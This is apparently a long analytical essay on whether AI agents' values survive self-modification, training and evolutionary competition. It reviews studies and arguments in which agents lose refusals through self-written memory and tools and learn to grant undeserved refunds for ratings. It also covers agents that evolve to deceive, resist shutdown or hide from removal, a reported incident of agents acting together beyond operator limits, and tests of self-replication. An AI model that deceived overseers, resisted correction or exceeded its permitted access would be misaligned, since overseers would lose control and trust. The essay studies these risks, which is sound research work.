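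In one of the three games, the public goods game, an agent can keep one unit or contribute it. The game doubles the contributions and shares them equally among the *n* agents, so a contributor gets back 2/*n* of its own unit, which is half a unit in a group of 4 and about 0.03 in a group of 64. Contributing always reduces the contributor's own payoff, but everyone does better if all contribute. The other two games involve preventing a disaster and sharing a resource that can run out.

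The probability that user *i* copies user *j* depends on the difference between their payoffs, π, on a scale from 0 to 1:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(π_*j* − π_*i*)))

Users with equal payoffs copy each other half the time, and the largest possible payoff difference raises that probability only to 73%. But a choice that keeps a payoff advantage of 0.01 gains about 0.005 in log-odds each generation, or about 10 over the 2,000 generations of each run. That would be enough to take it from 1% to 99% of users if nothing opposed it.

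| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled from the lowest possible (0%) to the highest (100%). Willis and colleagues ran no simulation without selection, but the rules differ for the two attitudes only through their payoffs, so each attitude would average 50% if payoffs made no difference. Selection therefore strongly disfavoured the Collective attitude in large groups and slightly favoured it in small groups playing the shared-resource game.

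Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help because some of them consist entirely of Collective agents and do very well. If half the users are Collective, one in 16 groups of 4 is entirely Collective by chance, compared with about one in 18 billion billion groups of 64. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty, the trouble of switching, and user preferences other than payoff, so it shows only the direction of the pressure.

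Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, kept each group at six players and varied the size of the whole population. Each player starts with 40 units and may put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units (an equal share is 20 each), a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*.

Four of the five models tested contributed even when *p* was zero, although this lowered their own payoff and helped nobody. With neutral wording, three of these models gave between 18 and 20 units at zero risk. Telling them that only their own payoff mattered cut this to between 0.3 and 4.8 units. Their contributions look more like a default response to the prompt than a considered concern for the group, and a short change to the prompt could remove most of them without any selection.

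Huynh and colleagues then used the measured payoffs to calculate which model would spread if agents copied those that earned more. In a population of six, where all agents play in the same group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually stopped contributing in the last round. At *p* = 0.9, groups shaped by this selection reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups made up of a model chosen at random. In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, a model that gave its exact share almost every time.

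The difference comes from which agents compare payoffs. Suppose five players contribute 20 units each and the sixth contributes 18, leaving the pool two units short. With *p* = 0.9, the five can expect to keep 2.0 units each and the sixth 2.2, so the sixth does best at that table. But players at a table where everyone gives 20 keep 20 each, so the sixth player looks successful only when compared with others at its own table. A larger population therefore helped cooperation here, while larger groups harmed it in the simulations by Willis and colleagues.

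Neither result shows cooperation being lost through disuse, because selection within a group opposes contributing, which lowers an agent's payoff relative to the other members. Huynh and colleagues also cite an experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues (2026) in which evolving prompts came to defect when selection acted on individuals but stayed cooperative when it acted on groups.

### Agents that rewrite their own notes

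An agent can also change without competing against others. Developers increasingly let agents record what worked, write new tools and revise their own instructions. Later versions of an agent inherit these changes, and feedback on its work influences which changes it makes.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied a coding agent based on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a standard set of software problems three times, summarising useful strategies in its memory. They tested it on requests for harmful code before it had any memory and again with these strategies in its memory. The share of requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

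The agent began as the same model with an empty memory, and its weights had not changed, so deleting the notes would return refusal to its original level. The agent would also lose what it had learned about coding. The experiment doesn't show why the notes had this effect. They may have encouraged the agent to finish whatever task it received, or any long set of coding notes might have weakened refusal. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing an agent with equally long notes on another subject.

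In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, the cause was easier to trace. They simulated 100 rounds of conversations between customers and a service agent that remembered its past ratings. The agent behaved safely until about round 60, then abruptly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it learned from this to associate refunds with good ratings. Here the feedback directly opposed the trait, because refusing undeserved refunds would have earned worse ratings.

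Shao and colleagues also let a program search for a better coding workflow, the sequence of steps an agent follows. The best workflow made three separate attempts at each problem and combined them into one answer. Refusal of harmful requests dropped from 36.3% to 5.6%. The step that chose among the attempts favored more detailed answers, and real malicious code is more detailed than a harmless imitation.

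Making three attempts may by itself explain much of the drop in refusals. If each attempt independently refused 36.3% of the time and the last step always chose an attempt that didn't refuse if there was one, the agent would refuse only when all three attempts did, or 4.8% of the time (0.363³). The attempts are not independent, since some requests are more obviously harmful than others, but the calculation shows how a change that looks harmless can remove most refusals without altering the model.

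These experiments compare an agent with its earlier self, so differences between single runs could account for some of the change. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) added a matched agent that couldn't change itself. The agents act as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Each sequence has five tasks during which one agent may revise its instructions, memory or tools, followed by five tests of whether it behaves safely. Feedback tells the agent whether it completed a task but never whether it acted safely.

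Agents that had changed themselves completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for unchanged agents. The changed agents also failed the safety criteria in 316 of 720 tests, while the unchanged agents failed in none. The test design favored the unchanged agents, because the researchers had selected tests that the unchanged agent passed and then revised them to find cases where only the changed agent failed.

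A fairer comparison uses every version of the tests that the search produced. The changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the unchanged agents failed 833 (24%). Only the changed agent failed in 514 cases, and only the unchanged agent failed in 242. Self-modification therefore made failures about a third more common overall, though it sometimes prevented them. The difference may be smaller on ordinary tasks, because the search was designed to find tasks that would expose it.

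Changes to tools did the most harm, with failures in 56% of tests, compared with 39% for changes to instructions and 37% for changes to memory. One agent, for instance, wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when hiding them by default would have been safer. Das and colleagues found that many failures occurred because the agent applied a rule everywhere after it had been useful for one task. Safety declined because the habits that raised task completion also affected how the agent handled private information.

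### Catastrophic forgetting

Prompts and notes don't change a model's weights, but further training does. Because all of a model's abilities share the same weights, training on new material can destroy an old ability, often quickly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

The process is easiest to see in a single training step. Let *L*(θ) be the error on an old task when the weights are θ, and let *g* be the gradient on the new task, meaning the direction in which a change in the weights would increase the new task's error fastest. Training takes a small step of size η in the opposite direction. The error on the old task then becomes approximately

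*L*(θ − η*g*) ≈ *L*(θ) − η(*g*·*h*) + ½η²(*g*ᵀ*Hg*)

Here *h* is the gradient on the old task, and *H* describes how sharply the old task's error curves as the weights change. The middle term lowers the old error if *g* and *h* point in similar directions, so learning the new task also improves the old ability, but it raises the old error and weakens that ability if they point in opposite directions.

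When the model has already learned the old task well, *h* is close to zero and only the last term remains. That term can't be negative at a minimum of the old error, so the step either harms the old ability or leaves it unchanged. The harm grows with the square of the distance moved, so ten steps in the same direction do about a hundred times as much harm as one. The old ability survives if it doesn't depend on the weights that change, just as an unselected function survives if it has its own genes and evolution alters other parts of the genome.

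Forgetting therefore differs from the decay of a neutral gene. Each training step changes the whole model at once in a direction determined by the new task, and no variant has to spread through a population. But mixing old examples into the new training protects an old ability much as occasional use protects a gene, because the old task then also affects the direction of each step.

Shao and colleagues measured a similar effect in models that trained themselves. In one method, a model invented coding problems and learned by solving them. Every model they tested this way became less safe on standard tests, even though the self-made training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and tested two of the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually, unlike the sudden collapse of the service agent. An agent that operated a computer lost its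 habit of refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing links.

Das and colleagues cite similar findings for ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. Harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, and training a model to be more helpful can make it careless with private information. Part of the reason may be that helpfulness and refusal conflict. A model that learns to complete every request in its training data becomes more likely to complete other requests too, so some of the loss attributed to forgetting could be a side effect of a trait that training rewards.

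Competition for approval may have this effect too. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned agents to win audiences' approval in a competitive setting and found that harmful behaviour increased. This experiment is closer to selection than self-training is, because approval determined what the agents learned. But honesty was probably not an unused trait here. If misleading claims won more approval, the training worked against it.

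### How easily safety returns

Shao and colleagues tried a simple repair for each kind of change. Restoring safety took little effort in some cases, but the repairs usually restored only part of it.

| What had changed | Measure of safety | Before the change | After it | After the repair | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of a coding agent | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | An instruction to treat memories only as references |
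| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | A safety instruction at the step that combines answers |
| Weights of a self-trained model | Safe responses | above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% | Additional safety training |

The two added instructions recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals. Removing the cause would not always be simple either, because the memory also contains useful strategies.

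An agent can have a capacity that it rarely uses. When Shao and colleagues offered agents software that contained hidden malicious code, the best model refused only 7.3% of it. When the prompt told the agent to assess whether the software was safe, the same model refused 69%. The low initial rate was not a loss, because the model had not done better earlier, but it shows that a low score can reflect a failure to look for danger as much as an inability to recognise it.

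Safety also survived in many of the SEABench trials, where agents that had changed themselves passed 56% of the safety tests even though the search was designed to find failures. The result depended strongly on the model. After changes to memory, the agent based on Grok 4.3 failed 19% of its tests and the one based on Kimi K2.5 failed 70%. Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning before it acts. In a test with Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst when the danger was inside a tool, because the agent's reasoning could then look harmless.

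### A claim that the loss is inevitable

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a much stronger claim. They argue that a society of agents can't keep improving itself, remain completely isolated from human correction and stay safe. Their proof represents human standards as a probability distribution π* over possible outputs. The safety gap at round *t* is the divergence between this and *P_t*, the distribution of what the agents produce:

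*D*(π* ‖ *P_t*) = Σ π*(*z*) log(π*(*z*) / *P_t*(*z*))

The sum runs over every possible output *z*. The gap is zero when the agents match the standard, and it grows as they become less likely to produce outputs that the standard favours.

In an isolated society, the next state of the agents' weights, Θ_{*t*+1}, depends only on the current state, Θ_*t*. A standard result in information theory then says that the weights can't come to contain more information about the standard:

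*I*(π*; Θ_{*t*+1}) ≤ *I*(π*; Θ_*t*)

The two sides can be equal, however, because agents that kept an exact copy of their original rules would lose no information about them. The inequality shows that an isolated society can't recover information it has lost, but not that it must lose any.

In the proof, agents lose safe behaviours because they learn from a sample of only *N* of their own outputs. If a safe behaviour has probability *P*, the chance that it never appears in the sample is (1 − *P*)^*N*. With 1,000 outputs, a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand is missing from 37% of samples, while one that occurs once in a hundred is missing from about one in 23,000. Training therefore renews common safe behaviours in almost every round but often misses rare ones.

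Wang and colleagues then assume "locality of maintenance", meaning that if nothing in the sample resembles a behaviour, the next round of training reduces that behaviour's probability by at least a fixed fraction on average, apart from a small error term. This is close to the formula for neutral decay, with the fraction lost per round in place of the mutation rate. They are therefore assuming that unused safe behaviour fades, which is the point in dispute. Catastrophic forgetting makes the assumption plausible for some behaviours, but a behaviour that shares mechanisms with something the agents still practise might persist, as AND and OR did in Avida.

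Wang and colleagues ran two kinds of self-improving system for 20 rounds, using agents based on the small model Qwen3-8B. In one, agents trained each other by setting and answering questions. In the other, they talked to each other and stored summaries. Both systems became less truthful and easier to trick into giving harmful answers. In the first system, which trained the agents' weights, the average harm score under attack rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers compared each system with its own earlier rounds and describe no matching system that received outside correction, so the results don't show whether isolation caused the decline.

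They also describe conversations on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, including one in which agents elaborated an invented religion. These examples don't show a trend, because no one measured how the same agents behaved earlier. In one case, a human user's post started the exchange, so the society wasn't closed.

One proposed remedy is to save earlier versions of the agents and return to the last safe one if they drift too far, much as Lenski's group can restart a population from frozen samples. Another is to have an outside checker remove unsafe material before the agents learn from it, which would amount to renewed selection for safe behaviour.

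### What the controls can separate

The experiments differ in what later agents inherit, what determines which changes spread, and which comparison would show what caused a loss.

| Experiment | What later agents inherit | What favours a change | Comparison | How selection or feedback treated the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token market, Pilgrim and colleagues | System prompt | Avoiding bankruptcy | Random replacement with the same mutations | Accuracy had no price but depended on costly working |
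| Giving game, Vallinder and Hughes | Strategies, through advice | Belonging to the richer half | None without selection | Generosity reduced the giver's funds but could bring later gifts |
| Attitudes, Willis and colleagues | Choice of model and attitude | Higher payoff | None run, but the rules imply 50% | Cooperation opposed within each group |
| Collective risk, Huynh and colleagues | Choice of model | Higher payoff, by calculation | A model chosen at random | Contribution opposed within each table |
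| Coding notes, Shao and colleagues | Memory | Success at coding tasks | The same agent without memory | Refusal ignored, possibly correlated |
| Self-training, Shao and colleagues | Weights | Success at self-made tasks | The model before training | Safety ignored, possibly correlated |
| Personal assistants, Das and colleagues | Instructions, memory or tools | Feedback on task completion | A matched agent that doesn't change | Safety ignored by the feedback but correlated with completion |
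| Closed societies, Wang and colleagues | Weights or memory | Success within the society | The same system in earlier rounds | Safety ignored, possibly correlated |

Comparing a changed agent with an unchanged one can show that the changes made it less safe, but not why. Safety may have declined through neglect, because any change tends to damage it, or as a side effect of the changes that improved task performance. Separating these explanations requires agents that go through just as many changes, which are kept regardless of task success.

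Only the market experiment included that condition, and the unrewarded ability did not decline there. But the test was short: with two random replacements a round among 20 agents, the average prompt in the neutral condition was rewritten only about 2.5 times after the founders. If each rewriting had a 5% chance of ruining an agent's arithmetic, only about 12% of agents would have lost the ability by the end, and a tendency towards more thorough prompts could easily have hidden a loss of that size.

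## The argument that competition would strip AI agents of their values

In the experiments on language-model agents, researchers decided what counted as success. Since the 1990s, several writers have argued that an open economy of copyable minds would need no such researcher. Competition alone would decide which minds multiplied, and much of what people care about would disappear from the population. The versions differ in what the minds are and what they lose, but they share five premises:

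1. Copying an agent is cheap.
2. Agents differ in what they value, and their copies inherit the differences.
3. Copies multiply until something they need, such as computing power or paying customers, runs short.
4. A value that doesn't help an agent multiply costs it something, either resources or opportunities.
5. Nothing outside the competition, such as a government or an owner, protects these values.

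If all five hold, agents with such values leave fewer copies than their rivals in every generation, and eventually none remain, even if no agent changes its values.

The conclusion depends on every premise. If copies didn't inherit values, a successful agent's copies would be no more likely than other agents to share its values. If resources never ran short, agents whose values put them at a disadvantage need not die out. If a value caused no disadvantage, only chance damage could remove it, and that is usually slow. If a government or an owner were willing to protect a value, it could make up for any disadvantage the value caused.

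The earlier formula for the burden a gene places on a cell also gives a rough estimate of how fast competition would act. If some agents spend 1% of their income on something that doesn't help them multiply, and their rivals spend nothing on it, the first group would have a disadvantage of about 0.7% per generation. It would fall from 99% of the population to 1% in about 1,300 generations.

### Cheap copies and falling wages

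The economist Robin Hanson published an early version of the argument in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He imagined that people learn to model human brains in computers, creating minds he called uploads, before they learn to build human-level AI. Because copying uploads would be fast and cheap, he argued, Darwinian evolution could again become a powerful influence on human values. Most uploads would come to value life even when it was hard or short. They would multiply quickly and wages would fall, although total wealth should rise.

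In this version, the value at risk is reluctance to live a hard or short life. Suppose an employer wants a thousand workers for a month of dull work. An upload that agrees to be copied for the job gets all thousand places, leaving none for an upload that refuses. Hanson did not present this simply as a loss, because the remaining uploads would want the lives they had.

Gizmodo later quoted his explanation of why wages would fall so far. When people can make many computers quickly, the wage for each type of job falls to the cost of running one copy, plus that copy's share of the cost of training a mind for the job, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive minds to compete for the work. If hardware costs $2,000 a year per copy and an employer spreads $1 million of training over 10,000 copies, the wage is about $2,100 plus that extra. Without the extra, a copy that spent a tenth of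 its working time on music would earn about $1,890, which is less than its hardware costs.

If wages were $20,000, the same copy could easily afford its music. The threat to its hobby comes from the other copies, which are so numerous that wages fall to the cost of running them. Hanson agreed that minimum-wage laws could raise wages, but he saw a drawback for the places that passed them.

### Which values would go

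In his 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution", the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen to the things people enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, love, art, games and friendship. These tastes helped our ancestors reproduce, but he saw no reason to be confident that they would continue to do so. If people could copy minds, the most successful ones might do nothing but "non-stop high-intensity drudgery". Selection would act directly against these tastes, because an hour spent dancing is an hour not spent working.

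Bostrom also described minds that gradually hire outside programs to do their arithmetic, handle their language and make their personal decisions. A mind could give up each capacity because buying it was cheaper than keeping it, much as some *E. coli* gained an advantage by absorbing amino acids instead of making them. Eventually no conscious experience might remain. It would have disappeared as a side effect of dropping the parts that produced it, possibly without selection ever acting against consciousness itself.

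In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala (2012) quotes both of Bostrom's scenarios and compares them with the viral RNA that shrank when it only had to multiply. He thinks AI systems that don't have to respect human life and property may outcompete those that wish to protect humanity, as the shorter RNA outcompeted the longer.

Useless genes slowed the RNA's replication, but copying a model's files takes the same time whatever values the weights encode, which weakens the comparison. A value can slow an agent's multiplication only by affecting what the agent does, so we can't infer the size of that effect from the RNA experiment.

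The blogger Scott Alexander put the point more generally in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". Whenever competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing some other value, those that do so prosper, and the others copy them or die out. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, nobody has an edge and the value is gone. He also listed things that hold the process back, including spare resources, physical limits and coordination among the competitors.

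In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied the argument to the companies that build and use AI. He predicts that businesses will give their agents goals together with side-constraints, which limit how an agent may pursue its goal. A careful company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less careful one might only tell its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first agent's options and more, so it will do better whenever breaking the law helps it reach its goal.

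That reasoning assumes that an agent judges the risks correctly and that everyone else treats both agents alike. If customers could tell the two apart, the strict agent might win business that nobody would trust the other with.

Hendrycks expects competition to favour agents that deceive, seek power and resist being switched off. The values at risk are therefore honesty, respect for the law, concern for humans and acceptance of human control. He calls the winning agents selfish, by which he means that they increase their own propagation at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. This definition is very broad. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, counts an AI as behaving selfishly if it helps people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder for humans to interpret, something an AI could do because its users asked it to.

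He also expects evolution to be fast, with millions or billions of AI generations in one human lifetime. Copying might take only minutes, but selection also needs time for one variant to do better than another. If that takes a day, the 1,300 generations in the earlier example would take about three and a half years, or less than two months if it takes an hour. An hour might be enough to compare agents that answer simple queries, but comparing agents that manage a factory would take much longer.

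The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made the most recent version of this argument in "Evolvable AI", published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. The abstract defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Where people no longer control which systems reproduce, the researchers expect cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, which have appeared even in very simple digital systems.

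| Version | What would disappear | Main route |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 1994 | Reluctance to live a hard or short life | Direct cost, as employers copy more willing minds |
| Bostrom, 2004, on drudgery | Enjoyment of art, play and friendship for their own sake | Direct cost, through lost work |
| Bostrom, 2004, on outsourcing | Mental capacities, and perhaps consciousness | Direct cost for the capacities, side effect for consciousness |
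| Sotala, 2012 | Respect for human life and property | Direct cost |
| Alexander, 2014 | Anything a competitor can sacrifice for an edge | Direct cost or side effect |
| Hendrycks, 2023 | Honesty, respect for the law, acceptance of human control | Direct cost, through lost opportunities |
| Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026 | Honesty and cooperation | Direct cost, where cheating pays |

In all of these versions, the values would be lost mainly because selection works against them, not because mutations accumulate. The argument therefore doesn't cover values that put an agent at no competitive disadvantage. Ribose use, which reduced the bacteria's fitness, is a closer comparison than arabinose use, which didn't.

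### Does AI development count as natural selection?

Hendrycks begins with the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are variation, heredity and differences in how much variants spread. Companies already build many different AI systems, base new ones on old ones and drop the unpopular ones, so Hendrycks concludes that AI development meets all three conditions.

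He supports this with the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If *z* is an agent's level of the trait and *w* the number of copies it leaves, then

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*) / *w̄*

A bar marks an average over the population, and E also means an average. The first term, the covariance between the number of copies and the trait, measures selection and is negative if agents with more of the trait leave fewer copies. The second term measures how far copies differ from their originals.

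Suppose half of a large population of agents is honest, and honest agents leave 0.9 copies each while the others leave 1.1. Selection reduces the honest share from 50% to 45% in one generation. If developers then retrain a tenth of the dishonest copies to be honest, the honest share rises by 5.5 percentage points to 50.5%. People who can change the copies can therefore cancel the effect of selection, at least while they keep doing so.

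The equation works the same way whether a breeder, a market or a shortage of computing power caused the difference in copies. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) see this as the argument's weak point. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders choose which dogs reproduce. Breeders usually choose gentle dogs, and owners often put down those that attack people, so selection has made most dogs less aggressive.

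Boudry and Friederich use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which an evolving population can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Biological evolution typically works through small random changes passed from parent to offspring. AI developers make large changes on purpose and borrow ideas from rival companies, so one system can inherit features from several lineages. Most importantly, people with foresight decide which systems to develop and release. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by that standard current AI systems are domesticated. An AI that copied itself without supervision would have gone feral, like a farm animal that escapes and chooses its own mates.

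Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that selection is happening to AI, and then predicts selfishness from what selection does in wild animals, where nobody does the selecting. In an appendix, Hendrycks says that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but they think it determines which traits spread.

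The comparison with breeding can still hold when companies compete fiercely. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and regulators punish them. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, costly settlements over the security failures it exposed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer under strict regulation. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than either, because it has so many uses and engineers understand so little about how it works. They also warn that domesticated AI systems could be dangerous, since an army could breed them for lethality.

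Their objection is strong against the prediction that AI agents will become selfish, but weaker against the prediction that they will lose values nobody pays for. When a breeder selects cows only for milk, traits that interfere with milk production tend to disappear. Agents lost their accuracy in the simulated market even though it was fully domesticated, with the experimenters deciding what to charge for and how to replace bankrupt agents. Human control of reproduction protects a value only if the people in control want that value and notice when it weakens.

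Buyers want some values in their agents. They don't want an assistant that insults or defrauds them, and companies quickly correct one that does. Buyers have less reason to pay for an agent's concern for people who aren't customers, or for curiosity that doesn't help with the task. Domestication could therefore preserve some values and lose others, without any agent becoming selfish.

Breeding can also leave unwanted dispositions in place. In *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter account of the paper, Boudry (2025) notes that cattle, sheep and pigs still struggle for their lives after thousands of years of domestication. Farmers have had good reason to prefer animals that go calmly to slaughter. He uses this to show that breeders' power is limited, but it also suggests that a disposition can survive a long time when the people in charge have no use for it.

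An intelligent agent might work out what its breeders want and hide whatever they would reject. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent would do this only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain how selfishness arose. But an agent could also hide a value that isn't selfish, such as loyalty to a previous owner. They are right, though, that one such agent would not be evolution, which would need many generations in which better deceivers left more copies.

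### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction. In what they call a breeder scenario, humans set the standard of success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and human control weakens. Tierra was an ecosystem in this sense, because Ray didn't choose which programs survived, and parasitic ones spread although nobody wanted them.

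Many AI developers already act as breeders. They generate variants of a prompt or model, test them, keep the best and repeat. The disagreement is about how close this brings AI to an ecosystem. Müller and colleagues point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive and has a language model write a new version. The new agent may be better at writing agents, so the system can also get better at improving itself.

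Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that people still chose the tests. An agent's chance of producing offspring in this system depends mainly on its scores on two sets of programming problems, and none of the agents copies itself outside the experiment. He seems right about this example. But an agent's scores don't depend on its honesty or its concern for users, so these could still decline, as they did in agents that rewrote their own notes.

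Müller and colleagues also doubt that breeding animals and crops is a good model for breeding AI. Farmers selected for traits such as milk or the size of a corn stalk, which didn't affect the farmers' control over the animal or plant. AI developers select for intelligence, and humans control other species largely because humans are more intelligent. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control, which supports his view that skill doesn't lead to ambition. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it is weak evidence about an agent with bank accounts and software tools.

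Another objection is that AI agents have many breeders. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights. Because so many people copy and change agents for different purposes, Müller and colleagues think the process looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry points out that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of people making separate choices. He adds that varied tastes should make it less likely that all agents converge on one type.

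Because users have different preferences, an unprofitable value may survive if some of them like agents that have it and keep copying those agents. But those users must be able to afford the computing power, and they may switch if a rival agent does the same work for less.

Selection also continues after a company releases a model. The company may select for obedience, but an online platform may prefer the version that holds people's attention longest, and criminals may prefer versions that evade filters. Boudry accepts that this could harm society. He compares it with tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be as addictive as possible, and argues that the harm comes from human intentions, not from blind evolution.

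That answer helps decide who is to blame, but it doesn't show that agents would keep their values. If users keep choosing agents that flatter them, honest agents will become less common, even though a human made every choice and no agent wanted to spread. The domestication argument can't settle the matter without evidence about what users, platforms and companies reward. Boudry offers some, citing Will Rinehart's claim that newer models score better on alignment tests, which measure how far a model behaves as its developers intend.

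In July 2026 PNAS published a short letter in which Boudry condensed these arguments, along with a reply from Müller and colleagues. Boudry gives his side of the exchange in *What Does AI Want?*. Müller and colleagues argued that AI systems already learn to deceive during training and may soon use deception to gain leverage over humans. Boudry answered that a language model trained on human writing produces text that looks deceptive, but the model gains nothing by it. A moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring if the eyes fool predators, whereas a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it.

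Whether his answer holds depends on how people choose models. If convincing falsehoods attract more users, and developers build the next version from the most popular model, the model's future does depend on deceiving people. Boudry thinks selection currently works against deception, because laboratories train against it when they notice it.

Müller and colleagues also replied that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, because nobody will understand their workings. Boudry concedes this but notes that dog breeders knew nothing of genetics either. But dogs don't adjust their behaviour to what they know about a breeder's criteria. And as in the example of the two honest traders, agents with different values can behave the same way. Breeders who see only behaviour could keep choosing honest conduct while the value behind it disappeared, and would find out only when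 honesty was no longer an advantage.

Boudry and Friederich, like their opponents, accept that AI agents competing for survival over many generations without human supervision would probably evolve to protect themselves and resist reprogramming. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, though he thinks someone will probably release one eventually, by accident or on purpose.

### Can AI systems copy themselves without help?

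To reproduce without help, an AI system would have to obtain its own weights, find computers to run on, install a working copy and keep it running, which usually costs money. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested these abilities separately with a set of tasks called RepliBench. The best of five models passed more than half its attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The models could rent computers and copy weights out of poorly protected systems, but struggled to pass identity checks and to make copies that would last. The researchers concluded that none of the models was yet a credible threat. AI agents have improved greatly since then, so the result probably understates what current systems can do.

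In July 2026, OpenAI's agents acted together beyond the limits their operators had set and broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluation group METR investigated the incident in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay cited the break-in as evidence that agents already use strategies of self-preservation and replication.

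The break-in weakens any argument that relies on developers keeping agents contained. It is weaker evidence of a population evolving by itself. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them, so they were still pursuing a standard that people had set. For a population to evolve by itself, copies would also have to keep running without an operator, differ from one another and pass on their differences for many generations.

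If such a population did become established, attempts to remove it would select for agents that escape removal, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose each sweep deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only 90% of a variant that hides better. The ratio of the variant to ordinary copies grows tenfold with every sweep, so the variant could go from one copy in a thousand to half the population in three sweeps. Boudry expects an arms race with no final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. But a willingness to be switched off would be unlikely to survive, because the agents that had it would be the easiest to remove.

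## What would decide whether an AI value survives competition

Most values would disadvantage an agent less than a willingness to be switched off would, and some would not disadvantage it at all. If the argument from competition is right, any value that puts an agent at a disadvantage eventually disappears, but if the disadvantage is small, this could take a very long time.

### How much a value costs

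Suppose two lineages of agents do the same work on the same kind of computer. One reinvests everything it earns in more copies of itself. The other spends a fraction *c* of its income on its values, perhaps on art or on help for people who can't pay, and reinvests the rest. While the first lineage doubles *n* times, the second doubles only (1 − *c*)*n* times. If they started at the same size, the ratio of the second to the first is then

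2^((1 − *c*)*n*) / 2^*n* = 2^(−*cn*)

The lineage that spends on its values therefore loses half its size relative to its rival every 1/*c* doublings of that rival.

| Share of income spent on values | Rival's doublings until relative size halves | Rival's doublings until the spenders fall from 99% to 1% of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 133,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,330 |
| 10% | 10 | 133 |
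| 50% | 2 | 27 |

If one agent runs on a kilowatt of power, about 78 doublings would produce enough copies to use the entire output of the Sun. By then, a lineage that spent 1% of its income on its values would still be 58% as large as a rival that spent nothing on them. If the lineage spent half its income on its values, the rival would be more than 500 billion times as large.

Once growth stops, a lineage keeps losing share only if copies keep replacing one another. Lenski's populations could evolve for decades in flasks of a fixed size because someone threw away 99% of the cells every day. If agents or their owners could keep their computers indefinitely, a lineage that spent freely might stop growing but would not shrink. If the computers wore out and the replacements went to the highest bidder, it would keep losing share. How quickly competition removes an inexpensive value therefore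 depends heavily on how secure property is.

One agent can hold a value while another does the work. In his 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates labour, the values that direct it and the things those values are about. Parents can hire a security guard who protects their children without loving them. Similarly, people might keep their values while agents with few values earned the money. But the calculation above applies to owners too, because an owner who spends half of what the agents earn has less to reinvest than one who spends nothing.

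### Multiplying first and spending later

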